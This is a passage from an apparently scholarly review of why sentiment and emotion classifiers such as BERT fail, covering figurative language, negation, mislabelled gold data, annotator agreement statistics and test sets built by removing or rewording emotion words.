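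The remaining category, figurative language, has 9 cases, of which 5 concerned anger and 3 fear. In Imran's first example, whose gold label is anger, a commenter understands what a colleague means by "takeover" but adds that "it doesn't hurt to be a little more explicit". It is hard to see what is figurative about this. "Takeover" may have begun as a metaphor, but the writer is only quoting it, and the word doesn't convey the anger. "It doesn't hurt to" is a stock phrase for giving mild advice. If the writer is angry, a reader has to infer it from the correction of a colleague's wording, which seems closer to implicit polarity or pragmatics. The other example is more convincing. A developer says that some test coverage is needed and adds, "It's just not 'urgent'", with an expressionless face. The quotation marks suggest that the developer is mocking somebody else's choice of word, although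 a sincere reading is also possible.

*Lotus at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with a RoBERTa classifier that can assign several emotions to one text. The classifier received each text with an explanation written by Llama-3, a generative model. It missed the anger in "I felt fire in my stomach". The fire may be a metaphor for anger, but it could also be anxiety, excitement or heartburn. Llama-3's explanation mentioned only a strong emotional or physical reaction, so it added no evidence for anger. The paper gives examples of such errors but no count.

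### Idioms, negation and world knowledge

A much larger collection of errors comes from *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* (Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2019). Barnes and colleagues used six English datasets covering news, tweets, microblogs and reviews of hotels, films and products. They trained four models on each dataset: BERT, an earlier pretrained network called ELMo, a recurrent network, and a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order. They then collected the 1,113 test sentences that all four models got wrong, and judged that 277 of these had the wrong gold label. The remaining 836, or 11.7 per cent of the test sentences, became a set of hard examples for testing other models.

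They tagged each sentence with every linguistic feature that seemed relevant. Of the 1,113 sentences, including those with wrong labels, 132 (12 per cent) contained idioms, 97 (9 per cent) contained negation, 81 (7 per cent) needed knowledge of the world, and 58 (5 per cent) contained sarcasm or irony. Several less literary features were more common. Mixed opinions occurred in 185 sentences and unusual spelling or hashtags in 180, while 144 mentioned something desirable without praising it, as in "It had a pool".

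The idioms were spread fairly evenly over the positive, neutral and negative labels ("on a roll", "hit-or-miss", "pulling my hair out"). Barnes and colleagues doubt that a model can learn them from labelled sentences, because a given idiom rarely appears more than once or twice, even in a decent-sized training set. This is consistent with the idea that models have seen too few examples. A direct test would also require counting how often each idiom appears in BERT's pretraining text and checking whether the common ones caused fewer errors.

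World knowledge covers several different abilities. A reader has to know what people want from a hotel to see that "2 minutes from the beach" is good and "2 hours from the beach" is bad. One film review contains the sentence "Adam Sandler is to Gary Cooper what a gnat is to a racehorse." Someone who has never heard of either actor can still tell which one the critic prefers, but only with some familiarity with gnats and racehorses and the ability to apply the comparison to the actors. Barnes and colleagues found that the world-knowledge category overlapped heavily with sarcasm and irony, which often depend on knowing what is normally expected.

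Their analysis of negation is the most informative because it also covers sentences that the models classified correctly. They first examined whether the models fail to apply a negation when it is far from the word it affects. The average distance was only slightly longer in misclassified sentences (2.7 words) than in correctly classified ones (2.5). Negation of a whole clause ("I don't think it is a particularly interesting film") was more common among the errors (8 per cent against 3) but rare in both groups.

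The large difference between the correctly classified and misclassified sentences was in whether the negation affected the opinion. Barnes and colleagues call a negation irrelevant when it doesn't, as in "I didn't book the room myself, but it was lovely". Irrelevant negations accounted for 80 per cent of the correctly classified sentences with a negation and only 25 per cent of the misclassified ones. Barnes and colleagues conclude that classifiers learn to ignore most negations, as the shortcut explanation predicts. A classifier that relies on "lovely" and ignores negations will be right about the booking example and wrong about "The room wasn't lovely".

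Barnes and colleagues also used the hard sentences to compare two versions of BERT trained on film reviews. One was trained on 8,544 labelled sentences, and the other on about 155,000 labelled phrases from the same sentences, which show, for instance, how a phrase's label changes when "not" is added. The second version got 31.1 per cent of the hard sentences right, against 23.0 per cent for the first. Part of this gain is an artefact of how the hard sentences were chosen. Those from the film dataset were included because the first version had misclassified them, so its score on them is necessarily zero.

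Still, the gain was uneven. Accuracy on negation rose from 23.9 to 38.6 per cent, which fits an increase from 21 to 34 correct sentences out of 88. Accuracy on irony fell from 20.8 to 18.8 per cent, which fits a fall from 10 to 9 out of 48. A difference of one sentence is no evidence that phrase labels do harm, but irony showed no improvement even though the selection of the sentences favoured the second version. A model can learn how "not" changes "good" from labels on short phrases, whereas an ironic sentence often consists of phrases that are unremarkable on their own.

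### Sarcasm in film reviews, mixed feelings about products

de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers*, compared two kinds of writing. They fine-tuned BERT to label reviews positive or negative, using one dataset of Amazon product reviews and two of film reviews. They then fed BERT's vectors into four other types of classifier, such as nearest neighbours and logistic regression, and kept BERT's own output layer as a fifth. From each dataset they drew 60 reviews that all five had classified wrongly.

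Eight evaluators took part, four with a background in computer science and four in linguistics, and two from each group read every review. They saw the gold label and the model's label and knew which was which. They decided whether the human or the model was wrong, then picked one of six reasons.

The paper reports a consensus on who was wrong for 87 to 90 per cent of the reviews and on the reason for 82 to 85 per cent. But it counts two votes out of four as a consensus if the other two evaluators disagree with each other. Four people choosing at random would reach such a consensus 78 per cent of the time with three possible answers and 65 per cent of the time with six. The detailed figures for the product reviews are stronger evidence of agreement. At least three of the four evaluators agreed on who was wrong for 49 of the 60 reviews, compared with 20 expected by chance. Full agreement on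 the reasons was less common, especially for films.

Evaluators gave sarcasm as one of the main reasons for errors on film reviews, where it accounted for more than 23 per cent. Sarcasm was almost absent from the product reviews, where the main reason was ambivalence, meaning that a review contains praise and criticism and neither predominates. Ambivalence accounted for 40 per cent of the product errors according to the paper's introduction and 30 per cent according to its results section, which would be 24 or 18 of the 60 reviews, and is the largest category by either figure. A binary classifier has to label a review such as "Expensive but won't oxidize metal. Maybe better than soap" positive or negative, and a person who understood it perfectly might not choose the customer's star rating more reliably.

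The sarcasm category is also broader than its name, since its definition includes humour, metaphor and irony. The evaluators' instructions illustrated it with "Final verdict: you've seen it all before", which many readers would take as a plain complaint. A better example from the paper is a film described as a sleeping pill that works wonders. Because the category is so broad, the figure for film reviews is best compared with the combined share of idioms, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in other studies, rather than with the 5 per cent for sarcasm and irony in Barnes and colleagues' data.

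As in Imran's study, the model misclassified many texts that evaluators thought gave adequate cues. These included 22 of 60 reviews from one film dataset, 16 of 60 from the other, and 14 product reviews. De Andrade and colleagues re-examined these 52 errors using ten finer categories. Comparisons and contrasts ("uneven but often hilarious") accounted for more than half of the product errors. In one film dataset, a third of the errors involved references to people, films or events. In the other, more than a third involved idioms or newly coined words such as "less-than-magic". These fractions come from very few reviews, so they are more useful for choosing what to test than for ranking the difficulties.

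### Shares of errors and rates of error

The 9 figurative errors in Imran's study are 13 per cent of the 67, but the sample is small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 24 per cent. The interval for the 29 general errors is 32 to 55 per cent, so it is fairly safe to say that they are more common than figurative ones. These intervals allow only for chance in which comments ended up in the test set, not for mistakes in sorting the errors.

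A bigger problem is that even an exact share would not tell us whether figurative language is hard for the models. For that we need an error rate, the proportion of figurative texts that a model gets wrong. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$\frac{P(\text{error} \mid \text{figurative})}{P(\text{error})} = \frac{P(\text{figurative} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{figurative})}$$

The error rate on figurative comments divided by the average error rate equals the figurative share of errors divided by the figurative share of all comments. Imran measured the share of errors, 0.134, but not the share of all comments. If 5 per cent of all comments are figurative, models fail on them 2.7 times as often as on the average comment. If 20 per cent are, the ratio is 0.67, and figurative comments are easier than average. Programmers' comments are full of dead metaphors like "bug" and "crash", so the ratio would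 depend heavily on what one counts as figurative.

Joy accounts for more of Imran's 67 shared errors than fear does (14 against 9), mainly because more comments are labelled joy. But the models failed on a larger proportion of the fearful comments, about 22 per cent compared with 17 per cent of the joyful ones, given that the test set should contain about 40 comments labelled fear and 84 labelled joy. These rates are approximate, since a few of the errors are false alarms.

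The contrast between films and products has the same weakness. De Andrade and colleagues suggest that product reviewers use less irony because they concentrate on a product's features. If so, sarcasm would make up far more of the errors on film reviews even if a classifier were equally bad at it in both kinds of review. *CHEER-Ekman* (2025) reports that 41 per cent of a generative model's errors involved metaphor or idiom, but its sentences are about the bodily experience of emotion, where such expressions are presumably common anyway.

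*Classification of Hope in Textual Data using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) compares models that sort texts into several kinds of hope, no hope, and sarcasm. Sarcasm was, unexpectedly, one of the easier classes for two of the models. BERT found 77 per cent of the sarcastic texts and DeBERTa 82 per cent, while no model in the comparison classified more than 72 per cent of all the texts correctly. Unusually, sarcasm was itself one of the labels, so fine-tuning trained the models directly to recognise it. In ordinary affect classification, a model has to work out what a sarcastic writer feels without a label marking the text as sarcastic. Still, the result suggests that sarcasm leaves usable traces in the words.

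Another approach is to label the difficult texts before looking at how the models did. Martins, Vaz-de-Melo and Santos (2021), in *Why Do Document-Level Polarity Classifiers Fail?*, had people read 1,200 film reviews. They found 198 in which the polarity wasn't clear and 64 in which it seemed to contradict the gold label. Classifiers did significantly worse on these reviews. The comparison is fair because the selection didn't depend on any model's mistakes. But sorting reviews by whether people can recover the label doesn't separate sarcasm from other reasons for being unclear.

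Barnes and colleagues' comparison for negation follows the case-control design used in epidemiology, which measures how often a suspected cause appears in a sample of errors and in a sample of correct answers. This takes less work than labelling a whole dataset. Negation affected the opinion in 75 per cent of the misclassified sentences and 20 per cent of the correct ones. These are odds of 3 to 1 and 1 to 4, so among sentences with a negation, the odds of an error were about 12 times as high when the negation affected the opinion. A similar comparison for sarcasm or idioms would require reading a few hundred correctly classified texts.

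### Hindsight, overlap and the choice of errors

Everyone who sorted these errors knew they were errors. Someone who has to explain why six models missed the anger in a comment can usually find something unusual in it. That may be why a polite request to be more explicit was classed as figurative language. The sorters did not inspect comments with the same wording that the models classified correctly. Researchers could reduce this effect by mixing errors with correctly classified texts and hiding the models' answers from the sorters. Even then, a category would describe a feature of the text, which might not be the cause of the error. For example, a model might misclassify a sarcastic comment because an emotion word in it is misspelt.

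Many texts have more than one such feature. Barnes and colleagues allowed for this and assigned about 1.6 tags per sentence on average. De Andrade and colleagues asked for a single reason each time. Novielli and colleagues acknowledge that several of their categories may apply to the same text and that the combination may cause the error. When only one category can be recorded, each category's share depends on which one the reader thinks of first.

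The boundaries between error categories also differ between studies. Novielli and colleagues give "Are you out of your mind?" as an example of a general error because the tools lacked the idiom. Barnes and colleagues have a separate category for idioms. De Andrade and colleagues would put the same sentence under missed textual cues in their first round and under idioms only in their second. If Imran followed Novielli and colleagues' practice, some of his 29 general errors could be idioms, and his share for figurative language would be too low. Counting other errors as figurative, as with the "takeover" comment, would make it too high.

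Having two people sort errors independently at least shows how often they disagree. In *Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (2026), both authors separately sorted errors into Novielli and colleagues' categories before comparing notes. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71. Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance and 1 when they always agree, so 0.71 means the categories are usable but leave a good deal to judgement. Neither Imran nor Barnes and colleagues report an agreement figure.

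The results also depend on which errors each study examined. The 2026 study compared five fine-tuned transformers with zero-shot models, which receive only a description of each label and no labelled examples, and looked for mistakes that both kinds made. This selection should exclude some of the errors that Imran counted. For example, a model trained on a small dataset may miss "surprised" because it saw too few examples, but a zero-shot model doesn't depend on those examples and may well get it right, in which case the error isn't shared. Texts with a doubtful gold label are more likely to stay in, so they should make up a larger share of the shared errors.

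Nearly all the studies here kept only errors that every model made, on the reasoning that such texts must be hard in themselves and not just for one model. That is plausible when the models are very different, but Imran's six all learned from the same 1,600 comments, so all six could have learned the same misleading patterns. De Andrade and colleagues' five classifiers had even more in common, since they all used vectors from the same fine-tuned BERT. If BERT's vector for a review contained no information about the sarcasm, none of the five could have detected it, but a classifier using a different encoder might have.

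Shared errors are also a small part of the total. DeBERTa had the best micro-averaged F1 in Imran's comparison, at 0.61. With about 356 emotion labels in the test set, that score implies at least 200 errors, so the 67 that Imran read are at most a third of DeBERTa's. At least one other model got each of the remaining texts right, and those are the texts that could show whether a change in pretraining or vocabulary helps with a particular kind of language.

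Chifu and Fournier (2024), in *Linguistic features for sentence difficulty prediction in ABSA*, study a related task, in which a model judges the opinion a sentence expresses about one particular thing. Their selection is less drastic, because they grade each sentence by how many of the five best classifiers get it right. Nobody has yet graded figurative and implicit texts this way. If sarcasm became steadily more common from the easiest grade to the hardest, that would be much better evidence of its difficulty than a count among the hardest sentences alone.

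## Disagreement and mistakes in the emotion labels

When a gold label is wrong, a correct answer is counted as an error. Barnes and colleagues judged the gold label wrong in 277 (25 per cent) of the 1,113 sentences that all their models missed. In the study by de Andrade and colleagues, evaluators examined 60 hard errors from each dataset. They blamed the human label for 20 of the errors on product reviews (33 per cent), and for 10 (16.7 per cent) and 4 (6.7 per cent) of those on the two sets of film reviews.

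### Why the hardest errors exaggerate the problem

These percentages are much higher than the share of wrong labels in a whole dataset. Suppose 40 labels in a test set of 1,000 sentences are wrong, and a classifier judges 90 per cent of the sentences correctly, whether or not their labels are right. It makes 96 real errors on the 960 correctly labelled sentences. If there are only two possible labels, its 36 correct judgements on the 40 mislabelled sentences also count as errors. Wrong labels therefore account for 36 of its 132 apparent errors, or 27 per cent, although only 4 per cent of the labels are wrong. For a classifier that judged 98 per cent of the sentences correctly, the figure would be 67 per cent, because it would make far fewer real errors.

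Keeping only the errors that several models share increases the proportion caused by wrong labels. Models often differ in their real mistakes, so this filter removes many of them. Wrong labels remain because every model that classifies the sentence correctly is counted as making an error.

The six test sets that Barnes and colleagues used contain 7,162 sentences, so the 277 wrong labels amount to 3.9 per cent. This is a minimum, since they checked only the sentences that all four models missed. They did not check a sentence with a wrong label if even one model predicted that same label.

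In the product reviews, a label that seems wrong may be correct. The gold labels come from customers' star ratings, with one or two stars counted as negative and four or five as positive. One customer wrote "Rope completely broke off after a couple of months" and gave at least four stars. The rating may have been a slip, or the customer may have expected a cheap rope to last only two months. In the second case, the label accurately records the customer's opinion, and the text is a poor guide to it. The evaluators had no way to find out which explanation was right.

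### What guidelines change

Labels can also differ systematically from what researchers want to measure. The clearest evidence is Novielli and colleagues' comparison of four software datasets. The last column of this table, calculated from their counts, shows the proportion of all test texts in which polar facts caused a shared error.

| Dataset | How raters decided | Polar facts, share of shared errors | Polar facts, share of all test texts |
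|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Emotion model | 7% | 0.5% |
| Jira | Emotion model | 12% | 0.7% |
| Code reviews | Own impression | 61% | 4% |
| Java libraries | Own impression | 89% | 10% |

The emotion model was a hierarchy with love, joy, anger, sadness, fear and surprise at the top. The Stack Overflow raters, who also had training, based polarity on the specific emotion they found. A rater who found none of the six emotions in "I tried the following and it returns nothing" would have no reason to label it negative. The three researchers who labelled the code reviews instead imagined how they would perceive each comment if they received it, so a comment saying that the code doesn't work could seem negative to them.

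The guidelines probably explain only part of the difference. The Java sentences also come from Stack Overflow, but they were picked at random, whereas the posts in the Stack Overflow dataset were chosen because they contained emotional words. Flat problem reports should therefore be rarer in the Stack Overflow dataset, whatever the guidelines.

Whether a label is a mistake also depends on its purpose. The Java labels were meant for a system that recommends software libraries based on developers' opinions. A comment that a library returns nothing is useful to such a system, so "negative" is a sensible label. It is a mistake only if the label is supposed to record emotion. Guidelines can also cause raters to miss emotion or opinion. Novielli and colleagues found that raters had labelled some texts neutral despite an evident emotion or opinion, because they had interpreted the guidelines too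 cautiously.

### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually judge the reliability of labels by how often raters agree. Raw agreement can be misleading, because raters who guess will sometimes agree too. Kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Suppose two raters read 100 comments and each marks 10 as angry, but they have only 4 in common. They also agree that 84 comments are not angry, so their raw agreement is 0.88. If each had marked 10 comments at random, their average chance agreement would be $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$. Kappa is therefore $(0.88 - 0.82) / (1 - 0.82)$, or 0.33. If each rater had marked half the comments as angry, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

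Correcting for chance agreement can reverse the ranking of two datasets. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists sentiment datasets in several languages, with three raters for each text. All three agreed on 64 per cent of the Amharic texts and 61 per cent of the Hausa texts, but kappa, which makes this correction, is lower for Amharic (0.54) than for Hausa (0.61). Two-thirds of the Amharic texts are negative, so raters agree more often by chance.

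Agreement scores also depend on when researchers measure them. In *Towards Understanding Emotions in Informal Developer Interactions* (2023), annotators discussed their differences until kappa reached 1. That score shows that they settled on an answer, but two new readers might still disagree.

The raters of the Stack Overflow posts reached an average weighted kappa of 0.74, where confusing positive with negative counts as a larger disagreement than confusing either with neutral. The code reviewers, who had no guidelines, reached 0.41. But definitions and training don't guarantee high agreement when the labels are specific emotions. In *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding*, Kotaprolu, Maharaj and colleagues (2026) gave three trained English instructors 4,731 short scenarios with plenty of context. The instructors decided whether the main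 character felt each of eight emotions. Their average kappa was 0.43, and they agreed least on trust, which was also the most common emotion.

### How far the GoEmotions raters agreed

Demszky and colleagues report that at least two raters chose the same label for 94 per cent of the GoEmotions comments, and at least three did so for 31 per cent. The first figure overstates how often the initial raters agreed, because two more raters labelled a comment whenever no two of the first three had chosen the same label. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives an average of 3.58 raters for the comments that ended up with a gold label. If each of these had either three or five raters, about 29 per cent needed the extra two. If we also include the comments on which no two of the five raters agreed, the first three all chose different labels for about a third of the dataset.

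Since two votes are enough for a gold label, most of a comment's five raters may not have chosen it.

Raters agreed most on gratitude, admiration and amusement and least on grief and nervousness. BERT's scores follow a similar pattern, which the rarity of some emotions only partly explains. BERT scored higher on fear (F1 0.60), which is rare but which raters agreed on fairly well, than on annoyance (F1 0.34), which is common but which they often disagreed about. This doesn't prove that disagreement lowers the scores, because the emotions raters agreed on most also have distinctive words, which help a classifier directly.

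In two later checks, new readers judged the labels. In one, Surge AI, a data-labelling company, had its workers judge whether the original emotion was reasonably accurate for 1,000 random comments. They found strong errors in 308 (reported in The Next Web, 2022). Random sampling avoids the selection problem of the error analyses. But the workers knew which label they were checking, Surge AI doesn't report how much they agreed with each other, and the company had a commercial interest in finding errors.

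Surge AI's examples of mistakes include "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite.", labelled love, and "Nobody has the money to. What a joke", labelled joy. Surge AI blames the lack of context and the raters' unfamiliarity with American slang and culture. Scoring against these labels penalises a classifier for predicting disappointment about the cold food and rewards it for predicting love from the word "favorite".

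Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024) ran a fairer comparison in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4, a generative model, label 500 GoEmotions test comments, deliberately over-representing rarer emotions. Its labels differed at least partly from the gold labels for about nine-tenths of the comments. American evaluators then saw both sets of labels in random order, without knowing where they came from. Across GoEmotions and two other emotion datasets, the evaluators consistently preferred GPT-4's labels.

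A similar test with a fine-tuned encoder instead of GPT-4 would show whether unsettled labels cause a classifier's errors. The preference doesn't mean that most of the gold labels are wrong, because the evaluators had to choose even if they found both answers acceptable, and they never compared cases where GPT-4 and the raters fully agreed.

### What writers felt and what readers saw

The GoEmotions raters had to identify the emotions that writers expressed, but the dataset has no labels from the writers themselves. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled their own posts with the GoEmotions categories. Six readers then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Measured against the writers' labels, the similar readers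 had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.32 and the others had 0.28. Kappa between writers and readers did not exceed 0.45 for any emotion.

Readers did well when a post contained a word like "happy" or a phrase like "thank you", but badly with many Reddit posts taken out of their conversations and with "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which its writer had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Some of the mismatch may come from the writers. Many chose neutral for posts with clear signs of emotion, and Li and colleagues suspect that some of the self-reports are unreliable. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer service chats, reports a more familiar mismatch, in which participants said they were annoyed but outside readers saw a neutral message.

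Readers do much better when the task is narrower. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) uses 1,001 descriptions of events that made the writer feel a particular emotion, such as disgust at the killing of a famous lion. Five readers saw each description without the emotion word and chose from seven emotions. Their majority vote identified the writer's emotion in about four-fifths of the texts, with error rates of 23.4 per cent for the men's texts and 18.2 per cent for the women's.

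Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, also measured whether readers agree with each other. They collected 7,200 social media posts with images, labelled by their writers, and had three readers label each of 1,440 posts. The average F1 was 0.57 between two readers but only 0.47 between a reader and the writer. For joy, the figures were 0.82 and 0.58. Readers therefore often share an interpretation that the writer doesn't. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most readers share, and it scored 0.48 against the writers' labels, hardly better than a single reader.

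Bagdon and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on the writers' labels, and it scored 0.50 using only the text. This training gave it an advantage over the readers, but they could also see the images. The similar scores suggest that information missing from the posts limits both people and models, as the missing-context explanation predicts.

Given these results, a classifier could get a perfect score on GoEmotions by predicting the raters' labels and still often be wrong about what the writers felt.

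### Labels that keep the disagreement

If three raters call a comment angry and two call it sad, a majority vote records only "angry". An alternative is to train on the proportions, 0.6 and 0.4, so that the loss becomes

$$-0.6 \ln p_{\text{anger}} - 0.4 \ln p_{\text{sadness}}$$

If 60% of raters label a text as anger and 40% choose another emotion, a classifier trained on those proportions has the lowest loss when it predicts exactly 0.6 and 0.4. If it is trained on the majority label instead, the loss keeps falling as the predicted probability of anger approaches 1, so training rewards certainty even though the raters disagreed.

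*SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses the distribution of the GoEmotions raters' answers. Three to five raters per comment are too few to estimate the proportions for 27 emotions reliably, so the paper merges the emotions into six groups and discards comments with fewer than three valid ratings.

Researchers can also model the raters themselves. GoEmotions had 82 raters, who labelled about 2,400 comments each on average, but some labelled far fewer. *Beyond Majority Voting* groups raters who tend to agree and models each group's perspective, which provides more training examples than a single rater could supply.

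Both methods help where readers reasonably disagree about the interpretation, but they can't correct an error that all the raters made. If every rater took the remark about cold McDonald's literally, the proportions are as wrong as the majority vote.

### Errors on texts that readers agree about

Wrong test labels can't explain errors on texts that careful readers all understand the same way, and there are many such errors. After Barnes and colleagues removed the mislabelled sentences, three-quarters of their shared errors remained. De Andrade and colleagues' evaluators blamed BERT for half of the hard errors on product reviews and for 65 and almost 80 per cent of those on the film reviews. The evaluators knew which label was the model's, which may have biased them, but only a very large bias could explain all of these judgements.

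Wrong labels in the training data are harder to rule out. Suppose raters took 60 out of 100 sarcastic compliments literally and labelled them as love, and labelled the other 40 as annoyance. A classifier that can't tell the two groups apart learns to give love a probability of about 0.6. It then predicts love for every similar compliment, including correctly labelled test comments that all careful readers recognise as sarcastic. If the raters had taken only 40 literally, the classifier would predict annoyance, and the wrong labels would do little harm. Wrong labels are therefore mainly a problem when raters misread a particular kind of expression more often than not.

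*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) tested the effect of correcting training labels. A language model reviewed suspicious items and changed the labels of 31 GoEmotions training comments. This made almost no difference to the test scores, as expected for a training set of more than 43,000 comments. According to the paper, a more extensive revision might help. A stronger test would relabel the sarcastic and idiomatic training comments in bulk, then score the classifier on test comments that new readers agree about.

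## Tests with the emotion words removed

If a classifier depends on emotion words, removing them from a text should change its answer even when readers still recognise the feeling. Several groups have built test sets on this idea. But readers use emotion words as evidence too. In "He was furious that his brother had emptied the account", both "furious" and the emptied account point to anger. Without "furious", readers have less to go on and will sometimes choose sadness. A fall in a classifier's score is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how well people do on the same texts.

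### Tweets with a missing word

In *IEST*, Klinger, De Clercq and colleagues (2018) describe a competition they organised shortly before BERT appeared. They searched Twitter for words such as "angry", "scared" and "happy" followed directly by "that", "because" or "when", since the rest of such a tweet usually gives the cause of the feeling. They blanked out the emotion word, and thirty teams built systems to predict which of six emotions it had expressed. For example, the answer to "It's [blank] when you feel like you are invisible to others" is sadness. The teams had about 153,000 tweets for training, and the organisers scored their systems on another 29,000.

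A simple classifier that only noted which words and word pairs occurred in a tweet reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.60, and the best team reached 0.71. The organisers also asked people to guess the emotion in 900 of the tweets, with at least three people per tweet. People reached an F1 of 0.45, and their top two guesses included the right emotion only 57 per cent of the time. On these tweets, the simple classifier was right about 54 per cent of the time and people 47 per cent.

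The list of word pairs probably scored higher than people because the gold label depends on which word the writer happened to use, and the neighbouring words contain hints about that word that have little to do with emotion. The winning entry, *Amobee at IEST 2018* (Rozental, Fleischer and Kelrich, 2018), used these hints by having a language model fill the gap. In its example, "I'm [blank] than you", only a word like "happier" or "angrier" is grammatical. The model gave "happier" the higher probability, so joy got a probability of 0.90.

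Several tweets that every system got right had the letters "un" directly before the gap. The missing word was "happy" and the gold label was joy, although the writer was unhappy. Some tweets still contained a second emotion word. People identified disgust only 15 per cent of the time and most often took it for anger. Klinger and colleagues note that writers often use words like "disgusted" as strong expressions of other negative emotions.

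The competition is therefore weak evidence of whether a system can infer a feeling from a situation. In *CEFER*, Khoshnam, Baraani-Dastjerdi and Liaghatdar (2022) later tested the encoders BERT and RoBERTa on the same kind of data. Implicit emotion was harder than explicit emotion for both models, and adding information from an emotion dictionary improved results on implicit emotion by about 3 per cent.

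### Rewording a text until BERT fails

Sosea and Caragea (2025), in *Hard Emotion Test Evaluation Sets for Language Models*, kept whole sentences and changed their wording. They fine-tuned BERT on GoEmotions and, separately, on CancerEmo, a collection of health forum posts labelled with eight emotions. BERT correctly classified 1,745 of the 3,067 GoEmotions test comments they used and 1,603 of the 2,254 CancerEmo texts. Its F1 on GoEmotions was 0.59, but this score covers only part of the test set used by Demszky and colleagues, so it isn't comparable with theirs.

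Five undergraduates with training in linguistics and language processing then reworded the texts that BERT had classified correctly. They had to keep the meaning and the emotion but use fewer emotion words. After each attempt, they saw whether BERT still chose the gold label and how much probability it gave that label. They stopped when BERT was wrong or after four attempts. One of their examples is a comment with the gold label sadness.

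| Version | Wording | BERT's probability for sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Wife left me and I am just broken"; the writer has relapsed after seven years clean and no longer sees a point | 0.78 |
| First attempt | Mentions only the seven years, the wife's leaving and the relapse | 0.47 |
| Second attempt | "Leaving" becomes "abandoning me", and "relapse" becomes "stop being clean" | 0.42 |
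| Third attempt | "Abandoning me" becomes "not wanting to be with me" | 0.48 |
| Fourth attempt | "Stop being clean" becomes "pick up my old habits" | 0.23 |

The fourth attempt succeeded because the probability of sadness was 0.23, lower than that of another emotion. Most readers would still guess that the writer is sad. But the probability dropped most at the first attempt, which removed both statements about the writer's state of mind ("I am just broken" and the remark about not seeing a point). Those statements contain more than emotion words, because they tell the reader how the writer took the events. A reader who sees only the last version could reasonably choose remorse or disappointment, which are also GoEmotions labels.

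Another example took one attempt. "Easy money, thank you", followed by a name, had the gold label gratitude, to which BERT gave a probability of 0.99. When an annotator replaced "thank you" with "shout out to you", the probability fell to 0.21. A shout-out can express thanks, but it can also express admiration. Understanding it depends more on knowing the phrase than on inferring anything about the situation, so BERT might have failed because it had seen too few examples of the phrase.

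Sosea and Caragea sort texts into three kinds using EmoLex, a dictionary that links English words to eight emotions. An explicit text contains a word linked to its gold emotion. An implicit text contains no emotional cue words, as in "Not sure what will happen to me when I get home", which expresses fear. A misleading text contains words linked to a different emotion, as in "amazing, I love when the rules change just before the deadline", where "amazing" and "love" suggest joy but the writer is angry. The reworded texts included 2.5 times as many implicit texts and twice as many misleading ones as the originals.

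The main results for GoEmotions are below. ChatGPT received instructions and a list of emotions but no labelled examples. The second column is calculated from the number of comments the annotators had succeeded on by each stage.

| Test set | Comments BERT still gets right | BERT, F1 | RoBERTa, F1 | ChatGPT, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Back-translated | not known | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
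| After one attempt | 40% | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| After two | 17% | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| After three | 8% | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| After four | 3% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The results on CancerEmo were similar. BERT fell from 0.73 to 0.09, RoBERTa from 0.75 to 0.11 and ChatGPT from 0.73 to 0.16.

Back-translation, in this case machine translation from English into German and back, rewords a text but keeps most of its emotion words. It lowered the models' scores by only a few points, so new wording alone doesn't cause the collapse. But the comparison isn't quite fair, since nobody repeated the back-translation until BERT failed.

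### How much of the fall is built in

BERT's score of 0.05 mostly reflects how often the annotators managed to fool it. Once they found a version of a comment that BERT misclassified, that version stayed in the test set. Every version of the test set also included the 1,322 comments that BERT had misclassified from the start. The annotators gave up on only 93 comments, so BERT could be right about only 93 of 3,067, or 3 per cent. The second column of the table falls along with BERT's F1 for the same reason.

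Repeated attempts would lower the score even if later attempts were no harder than the first. The first attempt fooled BERT on 523 of the 1,745 comments, or 30 per cent. If every attempt had a 30 per cent chance of success, four attempts would fool BERT on 76 per cent of the comments ($1 - 0.7^4$). The annotators fooled it on 95 per cent, because their success rate rose to between 53 and 61 per cent after the first round. They may have removed more cues by then, or learned from the displayed probabilities which cues BERT was using.

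This selection affects the scores after one attempt least, because that test set contains every first attempt, whether or not BERT misclassified it. BERT's score fell by 0.10, RoBERTa's by 0.12 and ChatGPT's by 0.08. These drops better indicate how much scores fall when a person rewords a comment with fewer emotion words, although the annotators had already practised writing difficult versions.

The other models' scores are more informative than BERT's because the annotators never saw those models' answers. The original and final test sets share 1,322 unchanged comments, so any that RoBERTa classifies correctly count towards both of its scores. If we treat F1 as accuracy, RoBERTa classified about 1,779 comments correctly at first and 184 at the end, so it got at most 184 of the unchanged comments right. It therefore classified at least 91 per cent of the other 1,745 comments correctly before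 the rewording and at most 9 per cent afterwards. The same calculation for ChatGPT gives at least 81 per cent before and at most 19 per cent after. These figures are rough because macro-averaged F1 differs from accuracy, but the rewording clearly affected models other than BERT.

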